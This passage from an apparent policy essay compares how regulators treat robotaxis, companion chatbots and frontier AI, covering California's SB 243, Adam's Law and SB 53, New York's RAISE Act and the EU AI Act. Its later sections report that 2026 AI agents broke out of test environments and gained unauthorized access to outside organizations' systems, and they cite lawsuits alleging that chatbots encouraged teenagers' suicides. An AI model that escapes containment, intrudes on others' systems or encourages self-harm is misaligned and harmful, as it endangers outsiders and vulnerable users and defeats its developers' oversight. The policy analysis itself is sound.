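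The legal tools also differed. A robotaxi company needs new permission for each city and each expansion, and officials can stop granting it. Driver assistance comes as part of a car that the ministry has already approved. The ministry controls approvals of new models and major updates, but it had no equally convenient way to pause a single feature.

The hardest complication is that regulators may have frozen robotaxi approvals in 2026 partly to keep public order, because stalled cars had jammed a city of more than ten million people and angered its residents. Bloomberg reports that regulators had frozen approvals once before, for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. No safety failure prompted that earlier freeze. The safety inspections in 2026 suggest that risk mattered as well, because they would have done nothing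 for taxi drivers. A published account of the outage would help separate the two motives by showing whether the other companies' cars had the same weakness and whether anyone had fixed it before the permits resumed.

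## Chatbots and teenage suicides: AI harms with named victims

The failures discussed so far all involved vehicles, which officials had some legal power over before software began to drive them. No agency licensed chatbots when parents first blamed them for their children's deaths. Some of these chatbots run on frontier models, so these cases are better evidence than any crash of how governments treat frontier AI once it has identifiable victims.

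### What two families allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders, and Google, which had hired the founders. She alleged that the chatbot drew her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death (Associated Press, 2026).

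No court decided whether she was right. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the judge dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), accuses the company of defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it also alleges that OpenAI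 could have stopped the conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies liability. Families were still fighting the company in a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Politicians have sometimes presented these allegations as findings. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's two main chatbot laws, issued a press release in 2025 that described Adam as "allegedly encouraged" by ChatGPT. His office's 2026 release, *A Victory for Children*, stated that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", although no court had ruled on the allegation between the two releases.

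### From the first lawsuit to SB 243

A California Senate committee heard Padilla's first bill, SB 243, on 8 April 2025, more than four months before the Raines' lawsuit. Sewell's death could therefore have inspired the bill, but Adam's could not. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), Padilla wrote that when the Florida teenager died, "it became evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". Garcia held a press conference with him and testified at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. When the Raines' allegations became public in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam.

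But the legislature weakened the bill. The April version required regular outside audits and a reminder to every user, at least every three hours, that the chatbot was not human. It also restricted techniques that keep people talking, such as unpredictable rewards. The Assembly removed the audits and "significantly" narrowed the other requirements, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The Assembly made its last amendments on 4 September, nine days after the Raines sued.

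The Senate had passed the bill 28 to 5 in June. It approved the narrower version 33 to 3 on 11 September, a day after the Assembly passed it 59 to 1. Adam's death may have won over some senators, or they may have found the weaker bill easier to support.

That same week, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, demanding information but imposing no new safety duties. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September, after California's legislature had already voted.

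Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom knew about both deaths when he vetoed it, but objected that it might amount to a ban for minors.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Since January 2026 it has required their operators to:

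- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a human;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions for those minors.

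From July 2027, operators must also report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law does not assign an agency to enforce it, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

Companies acted without waiting for this law, and went further than it requires. OpenAI published a blog post on helping distressed users on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls a month later. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, which SB 243 does not require. Lawsuits and bad publicity may have prompted these changes, since both companies faced claims from bereaved parents.

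### Adam's Law

In January 2026 OpenAI and the child advocacy group Common Sense Media dropped their competing California ballot measures on chatbots and agreed to back a joint one. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, OpenAI's lobbyists had the year before opposed a similar bill that the group co-sponsored. The legislature then took up Padilla's second bill on the subject, SB 1119, which it named Adam's Law.

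The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with twelve other laws on children and technology. Maria Raine attended the signing with a photograph of her son, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026).

The signed text of SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires much more than SB 243. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing or substantially modifying a companion chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. An operator that admits children must limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a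 child or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a problem.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators must alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm. The law's text is less strict, because if the threat is credible and imminent, the operator can instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator must try to notify a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

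Independent audits begin by January 2029 and repeat every two years, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual losses but do not get the $1,000 minimum that SB 243 offers.

Legislators weakened this bill too. The April version required annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version with punitive damages and yearly public reports by the attorney general, neither of which is in the final bill. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that legislators narrowed families' right to sue just before the final vote, on the preceding Friday, and that Altman had tried to lobby Newsom. Gizmodo could not establish whether Altman influenced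 the changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

The law also appears to leave a gap of about six months. It deletes SB 243's requirement to remind minors to take breaks, presumably from January 2027, when most new California laws take effect, but the replacement duties do not start until July.

### Other states and Congress

New York regulated companion chatbots before California did, with similar disclosure and safety rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the state attorney general could seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

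Congress has been slower. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to protect children from chatbots in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House passed a broader package on children's online safety the same month. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

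State attorneys general have sued OpenAI without waiting for new statutes. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states' examples of harm include suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. These are also allegations that the states must still prove.

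### Did the victims drive the laws?

The evidence that victims prompted regulation is stronger for chatbots than for any of the robotaxi rules, and these deaths at least helped to set the agenda. The sponsor of SB 243 cited Sewell's death in the bill's first months, a bereaved mother testified for it, and the next law is named after a boy who died.

That does not require the identifiable victim effect, which did poorly in replications. Garcia and the Raines sued, spoke to legislators and made public what they said the chatbots had told their sons. Legislators may have learned from the families as well as sympathized with them, since conversation records are unusually good evidence of how a product behaved, even if they can't prove that it caused a death.

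Adult victims got less protection than children. Padilla's 2025 press release quotes Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, on reports of serious harm and deaths among older people with cognitive impairment and people with delusional disorders. SB 243's suicide protocol covers adults, but nearly all of Adam's Law applies only to children. If having known victims were enough to win protection, adults should have gained more from Adam's Law, so the victims' age seems to have mattered at least as much as their being known.

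Ambrose (2026), of the think tank ITIF, similarly argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children, and that many of the nearly 100 state chatbot bills copy rules for social media. Padilla himself compared chatbots to social media in an April 2026 press release, *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, writing that the state had seen the consequences of inaction there. Garcia's lawyer came from the Social Media Victims Law Center, so some of the legal expertise was also in place before the chatbot cases.

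Another law Newsom signed that day, a temporary ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, supports Ambrose's reading. Wiener mentions plush toys that told children how to light matches and find knives, but no child injured by one. The toy ban is stricter than Adam's Law, which lets children keep using chatbots. Banning a toy has much smaller downsides than banning ChatGPT for teenagers, though, so legislators could justify acting on weaker evidence.

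Cost may also explain why the other laws passed so easily. A pop-up reminder every three hours is cheap, and SB 243's reports were a minor expense even for the state. Adam's Law is more demanding, since a two-hour daily limit reduces the time teenagers spend with a product. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed it in a letter to Newsom, praising the bill for treating AI differently from social media and preserving teenagers' access to ChatGPT. The industry may also have preferred a law it could negotiate to a ballot measure. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but welcomed that the debate had moved from ballot proposals back to the legislature.

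A principled legislator could have supported both laws without being moved by any particular child. Teenagers were already using these products in large numbers, the alleged harm was death, and crisis referrals were an obvious remedy. It is reasonable to act under those conditions before a court has decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Concern for known victims would have led to much the same law, so it is hard to tell cleanly from the California record which motive was at work. But California also enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, two weeks before SB 243 and without any victims to cite, so the state is willing to regulate AI before anyone has died.

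The new chatbot laws are little evidence that officials are harsher on machines than on people. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. A person who did what the Raines allege ChatGPT did might face prison, while companies that break the chatbot laws face only civil penalties and damages.

### How strict the rules are beside those for robotaxis

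The California DMV, which already had its powers, suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash. SB 243 took effect 22 months after Sewell Setzer died, which was quick for a new statute. But the chatbot rules are looser than those for robotaxis in most respects:

| | Robotaxis in California | Companion chatbots under Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Supervised and driverless testing, a safety case and a permit | The company's own risk assessment, with no official approval |
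| After a serious injury or death | A federal crash report within five days | Notice to a parent if practicable, and preserved records, but no report to the state |
| Stopping the product | The DMV can suspend a permit at once | The attorney general must ask a court for an injunction |
| Restrictions on use | Limits on roads, hours or fleet size, if the DMV imposes them | Two hours a day by default for every child |

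The penalties are an exception because they depend on the number of children affected. A single negligent violation that reached 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million, far more than the roughly $2 million Cruise paid in fines. The same violation involving one child would cost at most $5,000 in public penalties, even if that child died, and the family would have to sue for anything more. A legislature thinking only of Adam Raine might have tied the penalty to the severity of the harm instead.

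Free speech law also limits how strict chatbot rules can be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243, arguing that even a mandatory suicide protocol regulates speech by its content. Courts allow such regulation only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. By the time legislators debated SB 243, courts had already blocked two earlier California laws on children's use of the internet. A robotaxi company can't raise that objection when the DMV orders its cars off the freeway, so even a legislature equally alarmed by a crash and a suicide would have more freedom to restrict the car than the chatbot.

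## Frontier catastrophe laws and the agent break-ins of 2026

The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine helped put chatbots on California's agenda. Nobody has died in a frontier catastrophe, but three American states and the European Union have passed laws to prevent one. The American laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. A first concrete test came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems.

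### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that the bill aimed to stop people from using the largest AI models to cause "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the attorney general could have held a developer liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the industry.

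The attorney general would have been able to act on an imminent threat, before anyone was injured. That is closer to the DMV's power over an "imminent hazard" than anything in the law California later adopted, although it would have worked through liability rather than a permit.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

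Neither objection concerns victims. But Newsom also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. A governor who acts first on known risks will usually act first where there are known victims, whether or not he feels more for them, because past harm is the most obvious kind of evidence. The veto therefore fits the psychological and principled explanations about equally well. It also fits the simpler explanation that Newsom was protecting a local industry. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley had opposed the bill.

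### Did lawmakers call the danger speculative?

Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. Eight of California's members of Congress were more hostile to the bill and took the unusual step of intervening against it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Senator Wiener answered Newsom the same day. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes him calling the veto a setback for oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, went through the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and argued that most of the safeguards Newsom found stringent amounted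 to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

The legislature itself had passed SB 1047, so most of its members evidently thought the danger real enough to regulate. When they tried again in 2025 with SB 53, they wrote more cautiously. Its opening findings state that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis weighed the danger of acting too early against that of waiting for evidence, and cited a safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

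*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a policy that doesn't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators could use later.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener based the new bill on their recommendations and their slogan, "trust, but verify".

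The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this to incidents in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
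- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A single suicide is far below that threshold, so the law does little for families like the Raines, whose cases come under California's companion-chatbot laws.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another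 reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger.

The company, rather than the state, sets the thresholds for how safe a model has to be. It does not need state approval for its framework or its model, and the law gives no state official the power to stop a release. If a company breaks the rules, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

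Legislators tightened one part of the bill and weakened another before passing it. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people and would have required independent auditors, from 2030, to check whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and dropped the audits, as the legislature had also done with its first chatbot law.

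### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026. The law has the same thresholds as California's and much of the same wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the revision cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

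New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that these laws are right to start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

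The EU's AI Act gives officials much more power. It has special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines without a casualty threshold. The risk must come from the model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the European market, either through the model's wide reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model could therefore count as a systemic risk because of harms far smaller than 50 deaths.

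The EU AI Act's duties for providers of the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and they must evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act frames these measures as requests, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

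| Law | Harm threshold | What a large developer must do | Can a regulator stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
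| EU AI Act | Significant effect on health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks | It can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall and fine a company that refuses | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The gap between the maximum penalties in the EU and California grows with a company's revenue. For a company that only just counts as a large developer in California, with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum is 3%, which is 15 times as much. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU could impose a fine of $600 million, while California's limit stays at $1 million per violation.

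### Beside the rules for robotaxis

The contrast is clearest in California, where a robotaxi company needs a permit before it can operate, while a frontier developer can release its model after publishing a document. The DMV can take away a robotaxi company's permit immediately, but the attorney general can only sue a frontier developer for money.

Even the fines for failing to report a catastrophe are low. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports about a crash that injured one woman. Under SB 53, California could collect at most $1 million from a developer for failing to report an incident in which its model killed a hundred people. The statute makes clear that the deaths themselves could still lead to lawsuits or prosecution under other laws.

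Federal vehicle law is closer to SB 53, since carmakers also largely judge for themselves whether their software is good enough. The important difference is that NHTSA can later investigate a defect and bring about a recall.

In a few respects the frontier laws are at least as strict as the robotaxi rules. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the five days NHTSA allows for the most severe robotaxi crashes, and California requires companies to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The EU's potential fines are far larger than anything Cruise paid. All these laws came before the harm they are meant to prevent, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order was issued three years after Elaine Herzberg's death.

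The laws also differ in what they make public. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, and journalists use them, while incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, CalMatters (2025) reports, and the first annual summary, which will be anonymous, is not due until 2027. There may be good security reasons for this, since a detailed report could help someone repeat an attack. But these rules help make robotaxi failures more visible than frontier AI failures. If the public hears more about robotaxis, that is partly a result of regulation as well as a cause of it.

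### The break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three other organizations.

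Anthropic did not name the three organizations. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of them told the company they had not noticed anything. The earliest incident was in April. No one appears to have been hurt.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, a rate that is hard to interpret because the runs differed and many may have given the model no chance to get out. It also counts only the incidents the review found. But those incidents involved three Claude models, one of them an internal research model, and OpenAI's models had done something similar. A fault found in several models at two companies is a stronger warning about the rest of the industry than a fault in one company's robotaxis.

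Unlike Cruise, the two companies disclosed the failures themselves, and two of the organizations that Claude entered had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. A regulator who cares about candor would have had less reason to be harsh. Anthropic also argued that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do, and a regulator might worry that punishing failures found in tests would discourage companies from testing. This defense is weaker when the test harms outsiders. Uber's car was also being tested when it killed Herzberg, and Arizona did not treat that as an excuse.

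### Why SB 53 did not apply

California's frontier model law, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI made its disclosure. Yet Pho writes that the state's position was that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold for an incident report.

The law's definitions make that unsurprising. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

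1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.

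If an agent breaks into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone, the break-in falls outside the first and third kinds. The second kind requires harm from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth is the only kind that never requires harm, but it covers deception of the developer, which a break-in at another company doesn't necessarily involve.

SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence before a catastrophe, so it is a serious flaw that most incidents must be reported only if someone is dead or injured. NHTSA's order has a lower threshold, since a robotaxi company must also report a crash that only caused a tow or enough property damage. Property damage is enough for the first kind of incident under SB 53's whistleblower protections, but not under its reporting requirement for companies.

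The injury requirement resembles the identifiable victim effect, but it probably exists because legislators wanted to spare companies from reporting every malfunction, and death or injury is an easy line to draw. As a result, the state may never learn of a frontier AI failure that kills or injures no one. New York copied the definitions almost word for word, so the company might not have to report the same break-in there either.

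The incident changed some positions anyway. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Senator Wiener told Mission Local that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 might not have done better, since the attorney general would still have had to show harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But a break-in at another company is easier to describe as harm than as a bodily injury.

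By November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were writing that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become "serious, documented concerns". They said the fixes California still needed included getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

### The European and federal response

The European Commission was better placed, largely by luck. Its enforcement powers took effect on a date fixed long before, which fell 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure and three days after Anthropic's. In its press release for that day, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission mentioned risks that had "recently drawn public attention", including AI acting outside human control.

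The Commission first used the powers within weeks. By early September it had demanded information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright from unnamed developers of the most advanced models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Copyright has nothing to do with escaped agents, so part of this was probably the routine start of enforcement and would have happened without the break-ins.

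Later steps were more clearly a response to the break-ins. According to the European Commission, its panel of independent expert advisers held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on the Euronews report, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

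That sequence is good evidence for the institutional explanation. Before August the AI Office could only have repeated its request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament earlier in the year that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory once the new powers began. Someone had asked her about the office's capacity after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model, so European politicians were already worried before either company disclosed a break-in.

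Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Any case under the AI Act could fail because both break-ins happened during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not apply to the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument may be stronger for models that were already on the market when the company tested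 them than for models it had never released.

In the United States, the FTC used a much older power, its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. So an agency does not always need a law about frontier models to start an inquiry. But the FTC would have to fit the break-ins into consumer protection law, for example by showing that a company had misled customers about its safeguards, which is awkward when an agent attacks somebody who is not a customer.

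### Officials reacted to an event, not to a person

The psychological explanation predicts loose rules as long as there are no known victims. The victims of the break-ins were organizations, and an unnamed company that had not noticed the intrusion was unlikely to attract much sympathy, but officials on two continents still investigated.

The two disclosures allow a crude comparison between OpenAI's one named victim and Anthropic's three unnamed ones. If identification mattered for organizations as it is supposed to for people, OpenAI should have faced the harsher response, but the Commission and the FTC sent demands to both companies. This is weak evidence, because the disclosures came nine days apart and officials may have handled them together. The larger number of victims in Anthropic's case could also have offset their anonymity.

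Salience is a better explanation. Agents that escape and attack other companies make a memorable story, and the Commission referred to public attention. But the break-ins were also evidence that developers could not always contain the systems they were testing. As with Waymo on the freeway, the events were both vivid and informative, so the speed of the reaction doesn't show which of the two prompted it.

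Regulators also reacted mildly. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the San Francisco crash, but more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, no regulator appeared to have restricted either company's models, and the Commission was still reading the replies to its questions. Waymo lost access to California's freeways within a week of the November construction-zone incidents, even though they injured nobody. An injury might well have made officials move faster on the AI agents, as the psychological explanation suggests, but they also had fewer ready ways to act. The DMV had a permit to restrict and a specific place to keep Waymo's cars out of, while California had neither for an AI agent. The Commission can request a recall, but it treats talks with companies as its "first tool of choice".

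New York may be able to close part of the gap without waiting for an injury or a new statute. Its new office can require additional reports from developers and doesn't have to limit them to incidents in which somebody was hurt.

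## Explanations that need neither victims nor blame

Officials who can suspend a robotaxi company's permit but have no similar power over a frontier AI developer would be stricter with robotaxis, even if they cared equally about known and unknown victims and blamed machines no more than people. But this difference in legal powers also needs an explanation.

### Inherited powers

Regulators already oversaw cars and drivers when automated vehicles arrived. American states have registered cars and licensed drivers for about a century, and Congress gave the federal government authority over vehicle safety in 1966.

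California's power to suspend robotaxi permits dates back to a 2012 law that told the DMV to write rules for automated vehicles, more than five years before Elaine Herzberg's death. Google, whose cars later became Waymo's, supported the law because it wanted clear permission to test them. The DMV used its authority before anyone was hurt. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, and one of the cars ran a red light. Within about a week the DMV had revoked the registrations of 16 of the cars. Known victims therefore can't explain why the department has this power, though they may affect when it uses it.

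For driverless cars, the California legislature already had an agency that could take on regulation. Nobody had ever licensed language models or inspected the companies that build them. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, and SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes.

The institutional explanation still depends partly on victims, because past deaths helped to create the older agencies. Nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, and Congress passed the vehicle safety law a year later. Nader complained that everyone blamed the driver and ignored the car's design. According to slides on the OECD's website, public reaction to a crisis or an unusual event often spurs risk policy, so frontier AI may lack an agency because it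 hasn't had such a crisis.

Inherited powers better explain how fast officials act than what legislatures choose to do. The European Union gave the European Commission powers over frontier models before any catastrophe, and California could have given an agency similar powers.

### Lobbying and competition between states

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Strict rules on frontier models would impose large costs on a few companies and slightly lower the risk for everybody. Olson's theory predicts that the companies will outlobby the public.

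Robotaxi companies lobby too, but they face organized opponents. Members of the Teamsters union could lose their jobs to driverless vehicles, and taxi drivers' fears of losing work reportedly led to the first freeze on robotaxi permits in China. These groups want strict rules whether or not a robotaxi has hurt anyone. A crash gives them a good argument, so a rule that seems to be a response to a victim may have come from people protecting their wages.

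Competition between states has loosened the rules for driverless cars as well. When California's DMV revoked Uber's registrations in 2016, the company sent the cars to Arizona, where Governor Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads" and mocked California's bureaucracy. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's cars killed Herzberg. Competition can therefore explain why robotaxis are regulated more strictly than frontier models only if it is stronger for frontier models.

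Competition between governments probably weakens regulation more for frontier AI than for driverless cars. A company that wants passengers in San Francisco has to accept California's rules, even if Arizona's are more lenient, but a frontier developer can move its headquarters and still sell to Californians. Moving might not help the developer much, since a law can apply to every developer that sells in the state, but a governor may still fear losing jobs and tax revenue. Countries also compete. Unlike a robotaxi accident, a frontier AI catastrophe could cross borders, so a government that expects a rival to build the same dangerous model anyway may conclude that strict rules at home would give up a lead without making anyone safer.

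### Good reasons to be stricter with a machine

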